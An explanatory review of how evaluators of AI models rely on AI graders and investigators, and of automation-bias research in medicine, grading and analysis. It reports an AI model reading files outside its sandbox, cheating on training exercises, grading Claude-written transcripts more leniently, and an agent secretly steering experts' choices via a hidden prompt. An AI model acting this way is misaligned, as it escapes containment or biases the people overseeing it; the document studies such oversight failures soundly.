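# Measuring whether human evaluators of AI stay calibrated and independent when they rely on AI

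## Who evaluates AI, and how they have come to rely on it

AI evaluators test what an AI system can do, how it behaves and what harm it might cause, usually before its developer releases it. People are responsible for the conclusions, but evaluators increasingly use AI for the steps that lead to them. An evaluator who relies on a tool for long enough may stop noticing where it is wrong, so evaluators' own judgement is now worth measuring. The subject has no settled name. Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators write about automation bias, researchers in human-computer interaction about appropriate reliance, and lawyers about human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) found in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that even human oversight, the broadest of these terms, lacks a common foundation.

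### Who judges, and what a verdict decides

Most assessment happens inside the companies that build the systems. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, ran most of its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the pair. The two are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. System cards are the technical reports that developers publish on new models. The research institute Simula compared several of them in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to see how transparent and verifiable they are.

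Governments have their own testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Outside organisations investigate particular questions. METR examined whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, and the security company Gray Swan attacked Fable 5.1 with instructions hidden in web pages and files. Individual experts also rate models. Specialists in virology and in chemical and biological defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with a version of Mythos 5.1, then scored how much it had helped them, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert).

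The verdict on a model determines whether it is released, to whom, and with which safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel biological weapon, but still restricted access to some of its biology abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, describes the chain of responsibility more fully. Specialist teams wrote a capability report, a separate internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and a designated officer decided the safety level. Most such arrangements remain voluntary. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of these practices legal requirements.

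This process can depend heavily on human judgement. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the benchmark scores that Anthropic had set for ruling out the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job. Because the benchmarks could no longer rule this out, the company based its verdict mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tooling. Anthropic expects that later verdicts may depend even more on expert judgement.

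### One assessment, stage by stage

The alignment chapter of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, which Anthropic published on 1 September 2026, shows where evaluators use AI. Alignment here means that the model behaves as its developer intends, even when it could deceive a user or get around a restriction.

People wrote most of the roughly 2,100 scenario descriptions used as test items. An "investigator" model then turned each description into a live session by setting the instructions, playing the user and making up the results of tools, so a model wrote most of the text that the tested model, Mythos 5.1, saw. The investigator could also rewind the conversation to try a different approach. Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, and a variant of Mythos 5 without harmlessness training served as investigators and together ran about 4,100 sessions. In a separate test of political manipulation,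 Claude models played the members of the public whom Mythos 5.1 tried to persuade. Mythos 5.1 scored near the maximum, but Anthropic declined to draw a conclusion, partly because success against simulated people may not carry over to real ones.

Mythos 5 also graded every session on several dozen dimensions, from sycophancy to help with weapons. Using a model as a grader is common in the field. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* explains that researchers have large language models (LLMs) mark answers because human grading is slow and expensive and the volume of testing has grown. Evaluators call such a model an autograder. Some studies find that autograders favour answers that are longer, come from their own model family, or use a certain style or certain keywords.

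Anthropic checks whether its models favour themselves or other Claude models when they act as judges, and the results are mixed. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, it used Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as investigators and judges. According to the third-party summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*, score trends agreed across the two models, and there was no sign of self-favouring. Mythos 5.1, however, grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, the first model to do so since Opus 4.7. This does not affect its own audit, which Mythos 5 judged, but it would matter if Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to judge its successors, as it did with Mythos 5.

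AISI proposes using a Bayesian generalised linear model to compare AI graders with human ones. The evaluator collects scores from both and fits a model in which each score depends on a weighted sum of factors, such as which system produced the answer and whether a person or an AI graded it. The weight on the type of grader estimates how far the AI's scores depart from the humans' scores, and the model gives a range of plausible values instead of a single figure. This measures disagreement, but it can't show who is right without an independently known answer. If the human graders have already seen the AI's marks, the gap will shrink because those marks influenced them.

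Anthropic generated tens of thousands of targeted transcripts for the whole alignment assessment. Experts reviewed hundreds of transcripts by hand, alongside what the company calls extensive model-assisted review. Claude Opus 4.8 screened training episodes for cheating and for signs that the model was thinking about its grader. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts that when Opus 4.8 was the model under test, Opus 4.7 summarised its training transcripts for reviewers. Humans do a small share of the review, but their work has been useful. During the training of Mythos 5.1, manual review found computer-use exercises that rewarded the model for guessing passwords. Anthropic notes that in exercises this complex, model-based classifiers often cannot determine what should count as cheating. A later audit found that about half of these exercises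 encouraged cheating or made it possible.

A model used for analysis can affect the tools that test it as well as the results. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 "extensively" to debug the infrastructure for testing that same model, fix problems and analyse the results. Anthropic warned that teams in such conditions "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". It did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, because it thought its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with coherent harmful goals and it had found no evidence of such goals. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that the company acknowledges the circularity without resolving it. The objection is partly justified, since some of the reassuring evidence came through the infrastructure in question, though AISI and two private testers also examined the model.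 A more basic problem is that Anthropic's answer addresses the risk of a scheming model, but an analysis can also be wrong because of an ordinary mistake that nobody catches.

At the last stage, reporting, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to many internal discussion channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Mythos 5 called it "an accurate and unusually candid summary" and listed three reservations about what the company had chosen to include. Anthropic printed this opinion in the card and answered each reservation. The company had commissioned such reviews before.

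It is harder to say how common each use is across the field, because the detailed record comes largely from one company, Anthropic. In thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Peter Wildeford credits Anthropic for a level of detail in the Opus 4.6 card that most companies would not publish. AI grading is standard practice well beyond Anthropic. AI-run audits are routine at Anthropic and growing, from about 2,600 sessions for Opus 4.8 to about 4,100 for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how, by November 2026, the company had an AI investigator examining the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 in each audit transcript and a judge scoring the investigator's findings from 1 to 10. Drafting is the least documented use. Anthropic describes a model that reviews a chapter and writes a short opinion of it, and still labels this experimental.

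### A signature under borrowed work

In this invented example, one evaluator combines these uses in a single week. It goes beyond the documented uses in that the model also drafts text. The evaluator must sign the alignment chapter for a new model. An earlier model from the same developer has run and scored 4,100 sessions. She asks it to write the script that averages the scores, explain an odd bump in one chart, and draft the summary. She reads 300 transcripts, each with the earlier model's score beside it, confirms that the figures in the text match the tables, softens two sentences, and signs.

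Most of her checks compare one output of the model with another. Suppose the judge treats some subtle form of rule-breaking as ordinary diligence. The session scores will look fine, and the script's averages and the summary will accurately reflect those scores. She can find the error only by reading the 300 randomly chosen transcripts. If the behaviour occurs in 41 of the 4,100 sessions, that sample will contain about three instances. If it occurs in four sessions, there is roughly a three in four chance that she will see none of them. Any instance she does see will come with a favourable score, which may reassure her.

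None of this makes her negligent, since nobody could read 4,100 sessions and score each on several dozen dimensions, and the judge may well be more consistent than she is. But a reader of the report learns from her signature only that a person looked, not whether she would have reached the same verdict alone or noticed if the model was wrong.

### The terms for what can go wrong

*Ground truth* is an answer known to be right, which can be used to score a judgement. For example, if someone plants a bug in a program, we can check whether a reviewer finds it. Much of the difficulty in measuring evaluators comes from the fact that there is mostly no ground truth for claims such as that a model is safe enough to release.

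*Reliance* means using an AI output as a basis for one's own decision. It is a behaviour, so a person can distrust a tool and still rely on it when a deadline is near. Gaube and colleagues describe appropriate reliance as stepping in when the output is wrong and trusting the system when it works well. Both are necessary because an evaluator who overrules good output also does damage.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated output too readily and to discount evidence against it. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 on biology received plenty of wrong advice, including quantities off by an order of magnitude and doses that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught these errors more often, while others carried them forward. In an error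 of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The evaluator with her 300 transcripts mainly risks errors of omission.

*Anchoring* is the pull of a first figure or opinion on a later estimate, even when the person means to judge afresh. Someone who would have given a session 6 out of 10 may give it 3 after seeing that the judge gave it 2. Any source can anchor a judgement, a colleague as easily as a machine. Anthropic tried to prevent anchoring in its AI reviewer, Mythos 5, by asking it not to read or anchor on discussion of earlier reviews of this kind.

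### Condition, as distinct from competence

Even a skilled, honest and disinterested person can make any of these errors. They depend on the evaluator's *condition*, the state of their judgement at a given time, which exposure to AI output, workload and long hours can change. Condition is distinct from competence (what the evaluator knows and can do), honesty (whether they report what they believe) and conflicts of interest (whether they stand to gain from one verdict over another). Institutions commonly check for those three through qualifications, record-keeping and outside review. But a virologist with twenty years' experience who has approved sixty correct summaries in a morning may also approve the sixty-first, which is wrong, and none of these checks will detect the mistake.

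Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* describes two ways in which a human supervisor's condition can decline. One is overload from checking large amounts of material produced by reasoning the supervisor cannot inspect. He cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. That figure may not apply to evaluators, who, unlike workers in general, are trained to be suspicious. The other is fading attention when the system is nearly always right and the supervisor has little to do. Both can affect the same person on the same day, and they call for nearly opposite remedies. In Hallsworth's view, language models add a further difficulty because their fluent caveats sound like a careful second supervisor, which encourages the human one to relax. Over time, condition also becomes harder to separate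 from competence, because people who stop practising a skill eventually lose it.

Calls for independent testing, such as Wildeford's for third-party evaluators "with real authority", mainly address conflicts of interest. There is evidence to support them. An outside partner, not Anthropic's own audit, caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. But an outside tester who uses the same kind of AI judge under the same deadline can rely on it as much as an insider does. AISI and Andon Labs, the outside evaluators of Opus 4.8, ran their own tests but also used the automated auditing tool Petri to reproduce evaluations similar to Anthropic's on a smaller set of scenarios.

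Proposals for measuring evaluators' condition focus mainly on calibration, escalation and resistance to synthetic consensus. Calibration is how closely evaluators' stated confidence matches how often they are right. Escalation means passing a doubtful case, with the doubt stated, to someone with more time, knowledge or authority. Synthetic consensus is agreement that looks like several independent judgements but comes from one AI source or from closely related ones. Evaluators resist it by noticing the common source and giving the agreement less weight. Two chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 judged its help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third gave it a 0. If all three had first read the same AI-written appraisal and then agreed, nobody could have known how many independent judgements the panel had made.

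## Automation bias in experts when the right answer is known

Few claims about AI systems have a ground truth, but researchers can measure automation bias in fields where the right answers are known. Most of their experiments come from medicine, and none of those below tested people who evaluate AI systems. But an evaluator looking at a model-graded transcript must decide whether to accept or overrule the machine's answer, much as a pathologist does with a computer's estimate.

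### Counting the judgements that AI advice spoils

In the most direct experiment, participants judge each item alone, then judge it again with advice from an AI that is wrong on some items. The researchers count *negative consultations*, cases in which a person changes a correct first judgement to match wrong AI advice. They need the first judgement because someone who answers wrongly after wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone.

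Suppose a reviewer checks 100 chatbot answers for factual errors, first alone and then with an AI checker. Alone, she judges 80 correctly. The AI judges 85 correctly, and their mistakes only partly overlap.

| Her first judgement | The AI's judgement | Number of answers | Times she switches to the AI's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | – |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 9 |
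| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | – |

She loses four right judgements and gains nine, so her score rises from 80 to 85. The four losses (negative consultations) make up 4% of all her judgements but 40% of the ten cases in which the AI could have misled her, and a study may report either figure. Her improved score is no better than she would have got by copying the AI every time. If she had given in to its wrong advice once instead of four times, she would have scored 88, better than she or the AI could do alone.

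When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance available:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A reviewer who first estimates 20%, sees 40% from the AI and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it outright. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, although around 50% would generally be rational for well-meant advice that is independent of their own view. The weight measures how much the advice influenced the reviewer, which is harmful only when the advice is worse than her first estimate.

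### Pathologists with a fallible assistant

Rosbach and colleagues ran the two-step experiment with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of stained tissue were tumour cells. Pathologists make this estimate routinely, and they often disagree. The estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same 20 with an AI's estimate. The AI was a working detection model that did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

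On average the AI helped. The experts' mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To count negative consultations, the researchers set a threshold of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires, and treated an estimate as right if it fell on the same side as the true percentage. Of the 560 judgements made with AI, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations. Another 29 were the reverse, with correct advice fixing a wrong first judgement.

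The experts' estimates came closer to the truth, but when they followed the AI across the treatment threshold, the change was more often wrong than right. Both can happen because average accuracy depends on how far estimates move, while treatment decisions depend on whether they cross the threshold. An estimate that moves from 60% to 50% when the truth is 48% improves the average without changing a decision. A move from 27% to 23% can change the patient's treatment, though it barely affects the average.

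The 7% figure could understate or overstate the effect of wrong AI advice. Its base is all 560 judgements, including those in which the AI was right, so experts deferred to the AI in a larger share of the cases where it was wrong. But nobody judged the images twice without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency between two looks at a difficult image. The rate is within the range of 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties.

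Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent. There were 19 in 280 judgements with the countdown and the same number without it. The mean error in those cases grew from 19.4 to 27.8 points under time pressure, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes the bias more severe. The evidence for this is weak, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. There is stronger evidence that experts relied on the AI more under time pressure. Average reliance, measured with a variant of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant change. The AI's estimate influenced experts less when it was worse than their own, but it still had some effect.

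The experts also rated their confidence higher with the AI (3.6 out of 5) than without it (3.3). Those who felt more confident while using it tended to rely on it more. An expert who has just adopted a wrong estimate from the AI may therefore not feel the doubt that would make them reconsider it.

### Cadets, and the trouble with percentages

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public sample was also aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

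In the easier rounds, where all the features were visible, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Using a statistical model of only the trials in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated the probability of switching at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These estimates describe the same behaviour but are about twice as high because they exclude trials in which the AI was right.

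The cadets also considered how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they learned that it had been tested extensively, and 4.6% when it was still in training. The public changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, though they say they cannot prove it.

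A simpler possibility is that the public followed advice more often because they were worse at the task. In practice rounds without advice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill may not fully explain it. But participants' background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the case for AI training as the cause. The two surveys also took place three years apart, in 2022 and 2025.

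Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount automated advice even when it is good, and find it far more common than automation bias. The figure probably overstates distrust. They count 516 trials for the cadets, about as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice would produce, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

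### Doctors who improved on bad advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the AI is plainly worse than the expert. The study used a model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Across the records of 6,928 past patients, the model's recommendations looked better than the decisions of the doctors who had treated them, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. The researchers built six vignettes from complex cases and gave four to six of them to each of 228 US critical-care physicians. A panel of five specialists had already rated every possible treatment, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the panel's top score.

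Without AI, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. With a single recommended treatment on the screen, they did so 56.3% of the time, although always following the recommendation would have yielded only 31.8%. The gain over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, but the bad advice clearly did not lower their performance to the level of the recommendations themselves.

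Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation chose that exact treatment 26.8% of the time, against 8.0% for those working unaided. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which looks like automation bias. But physicians also adapted the recommendations, which seems to have protected their decisions. When the advice was poor, they often picked a neighbouring plan, for example by keeping the AI's choice of fluids and changing the drugs, and these plans were much more often optimal than plans further away. A study that records only whether people accept or reject advice would miss these adaptations. One physician reported spending more time on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

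Other physicians saw a list of options to consider or a list of options to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected this looser advice to preserve independent thinking, but it brought no improvement. Physicians who saw the options to avoid followed the list even when it wrongly included a good treatment, choosing such treatments 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for unaided physicians.

The sepsis experiment's answer key is less reliable than the tumour-cell experiment's because it uses a panel's opinion in place of what would have happened to the patient. The experiment also compares different groups of decisions, without recording a physician's judgement of the same case before the advice. We can therefore tell that advice shifted the group's choices, but not which physicians gave up a right answer.

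### Checking an AI's work, one item at a time

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) uses the task closest to an evaluator's routine. Its 2,784 participants were crowdworkers, not experts. Each checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures and put errors into some of them. They measured undercorrection, the share of wrong figures that a person accepted, and overcorrection, the share of correct figures that a person rejected.

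Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They made fewer corrections and let more errors through, as the researchers had predicted. But their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The extra work made people more accepting in general, so they also rejected fewer correct figures. Whether this greater acceptance is harmful depends on how often the AI is wrong.

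The same applies to the finding that scepticism helps. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and the sceptics among them were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. But four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, and an error rate that high favours suspicion. The sceptics also tended to reject correct suggestions. With a system that errs once in fifty items, that tendency could easily lower their accuracy by more than rejecting the wrong suggestions raised it.

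Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they cannot tell whether participants missed these errors because they deferred to the suggestions or because they lacked the knowledge to spot them. An evaluator who checks a report's numbers against its tables is well placed to catch a mistyped digit, but much less well placed to notice that an AI judge has misapplied the definition of cheating.

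### Experts who resist, and experts who give in to anyone

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed experiments with systems that give reasons for their recommendations. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the positive findings came from crowdworkers, or from people with relevant expertise doing tasks outside their work. Three studies of experts doing their real tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found no bias also tested experts doing their real tasks. These counts are approximate, because the survey lists one study twice and its subgroups of positive studies add up to ten, but the pattern is clear enough. Ziadeh and Knoche think that people with no stake in a task put in less effort. The pathologists' results are reasonably consistent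 with this pattern, since they were experts doing familiar work and rarely followed the AI across the 25% threshold.

Some experts rely on AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), giving professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also wrongly treated the AI's reading and their own as statistically independent. If the same shadow on a scan could mislead both, agreement between them should add less confidence than a second opinion based on other evidence would.

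A reviewer who trusts an AI too little on average can still show automation bias. The reviewer in the worked example deferred to four wrong verdicts and rejected six correct ones. An average weight of advice does not show whether a person relied on the AI in the right cases. An institution that tries to correct one of these faults by urging more trust, or less, may only replace it with the other.

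Deference to any earlier opinion can also look like deference to AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the two by changing only the stated source of an earlier mark. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of its five answers were correct. For some teachers the fair mark was 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and for others it was 2. The teachers were told that the 5 came from either "a colleague" or an AI system, and then gave their own mark.

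When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI ended up an average of 1.58 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.38 for the other teachers. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The AI label alone therefore did not consistently make teachers more deferential.

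Seeing an existing mark may have affected teachers more than whether it was labelled as an AI's or a colleague's. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark. Even when the 5 was attributed to a colleague, the average teacher was still 1.4 to 1.9 points away, although the correct answers were listed on the page. Much of this gap could be anchoring on any existing mark, but without a group that saw no mark, we cannot rule out that these teachers would have graded differently from the answer key anyway. If a prior score causes most of the error, replacing the AI's score with a colleague's will not help evaluators much.

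### What happens when the AI is switched off

Experts who defer to an AI may also lose some of the skill they would need to overrule it. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

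The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, 795 in the three months before the AI system arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The size of the fall is very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

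The cause is uncertain too. The study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in season or patient mix could have contributed. Once a clinic has AI, the patients whom doctors still examine without it may not be typical. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

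A Norwegian trial has since looked for the same effect and not found it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI.

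This weakens the Polish finding without overturning it. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are still compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian measure excludes small adenomas, which are presumably the easiest to miss. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they had never come to rely on its signal instead of scanning the bowel, and were less affected when it was removed.

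### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

*Experience* seems to offer some protection against automation bias. Among the pathologists, reliance on the AI was 0.06 lower, on the scale from 0 to 1, with each step up through four bands of experience. However, an experienced expert may also pass over good advice. Goulas and colleagues found no significant difference by years of teaching. The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, held higher degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between subgroups were uncertain.

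Studies conflict on how familiarity with AI, as distinct from experience in the field, affects deference to it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and followed wrong advice less often, but the technologically confident teachers were among the more deferential, and crowdworkers who liked AI let more errors through. Knowledge of AI, ease with technology and approval of automation are different traits, and no study measured all three in the same people. Institutions should be wary of assuming that their most enthusiastic AI users will be their most alert reviewers.

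The effort needed to check an answer probably matters in two ways. Beck and colleagues showed that a small extra chore makes people more likely to accept an AI's answer. The difficulty of verification may matter more. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that it can cause automation bias even when a person has only one task.

Evidence on *workload* is mixed. The hurried pathologists relied more on the AI, but Rosbach and colleagues also cite experiments in which people under time pressure relied on automation less. A countdown also simulates workload poorly. In practice, the pressure on a pathologist comes from the cases still waiting, and an evaluator with 300 transcripts to read faces the same kind of pressure.

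*Accountability* has the weakest evidence of the four. Ziadeh and Knoche's comparison suggests that people resist bad advice better when the outcome is part of their job. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, but it made no difference. The bonus was only 75 pence, a much weaker incentive than responsibility for a patient. None of these experiments varied whether participants would have to justify their decisions to someone.

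The AI's track record may also affect how closely people check it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Beck and colleagues found no such effect when they made the first three suggestions either all correct or all incorrect. But three suggestions are a short record, and a reviewer who has used the same AI grader for months may have seen it give thousands of correct answers.

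## Deference when there is no single right answer

All of these experiments had an answer key, even if it was only a panel's opinion. But evaluators often make choices for which no key could exist. Suppose a model behaves well in 98% of its test sessions but badly in most of the few that involve handling money. One evaluator might report the overall average and another the worst category, and both could defend their choice. If an AI assistant recommends the average and the evaluator agrees, we can't call this a negative consultation, because neither option is wrong. As Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, research on overreliance usually assumes that decisions have a ground truth, and the term has no clear meaning without one. Measuring the weight of advice doesn't require a right answer, but it does require the evaluator's initial judgement, and people often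 have no view on such a question until someone raises it.

These choices can still shape a result. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) examines how research teams with different views on immigration analysed the same question. Their choices differed, though none was a mistake in itself. Teams that opposed immigration tended to count the immigrants already in a country, use fewer countries and measure the outcome with a single item. Teams that favoured it more often counted new arrivals and used more countries.

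### Tossing a coin for the AI's preference

A researcher can measure the AI's influence anyway by letting chance decide what it recommends. For each participant, a coin toss determines which of two defensible options, A or B, the AI will favour. The toss has no connection with anyone's skill or opinions, so on average the two groups differ only in the advice they receive. Any gap between their choices, beyond what luck would produce, must come from the AI:

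effect of the AI's preference = share choosing A when the AI favours A − share choosing A when the AI favours B

Suppose 100 evaluators must each report either the average or the worst category, and a coin toss decides which one the AI favours. When the AI favours the average, 43 of 50 evaluators report it. When it favours the worst category, only 7 of the other 50 report the average. The AI's effect is 86% − 14%, or 72 percentage points. In total, 86 of the 100 evaluators choose what the AI favours, but 50 would be expected to match it by chance even if everyone ignored it. If nobody picks an option merely to defy the AI, 72 evaluators would have chosen differently had the AI favoured the other option. The remaining 28 would have made the same choice either way, and 14 of them happened to agree with the AI.

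This works better for groups than for individuals. Over four decisions, someone the AI did not influence at all still has a one in 16 chance of matching it every time, so an institution would need many decisions to measure one evaluator. It would also have to use practice cases, because tossing coins during real assessments would steer its own verdicts.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, used random advice in this way with moral dilemmas. They showed each participant an answer in which ChatGPT argued for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The advice reversed the majority's judgement on whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, even among people who knew that it came from a chatbot. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two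 further studies with 1,925 participants and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's, but had no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately.

### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

In October 2026, Herdagdelen and colleagues published a trial that applied the method to professional work. The 50 participants practiced causal inference, which means estimating what effect something had, often from non-experimental data. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the assumption the trial tested, which is that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8.

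Each analyst received data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service, in which about 40% had enrolled. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4% and discontinue it otherwise, but had not defined productivity. A Chinese account of the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), lists the four analytical decisions and how often analysts sided with the agent on each.

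| Decision | The two options | Sided with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by how much it produces | 90% |
| Comparison | Changes before and after enrolment, or productivity levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Coverage | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% |

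Each choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. The fifth decision was the recommendation itself.

A coin toss determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. A hidden prompt told the agent to treat this preference as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision, and make the strongest case the data allowed. The prompt forbade the agent to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and let it change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that no participant suspected the agent's position had been set in advance.

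On the four analytical decisions, the analysts followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers had registered four estimates of the agent's effect.

| What the agent's preference might change | Effect in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option analysts chose on the four analytical decisions | 72 | below 0.001 |
| Which policy they recommended | 17 | 0.069 |
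| Whether they recommended a policy at odds with their own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |
| Whether they abandoned a side they had already taken | 53 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the agent's preference made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so the effects of 17 and 23 points were not significant.

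The 95% confidence interval for the 72-point effect runs from 60 to 83, so even at the low end the coin flip determined more than half of the analytical choices. The 53-point effect is based on a smaller set of 38 cases in which an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts switched about 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, and about 6% when it agreed.

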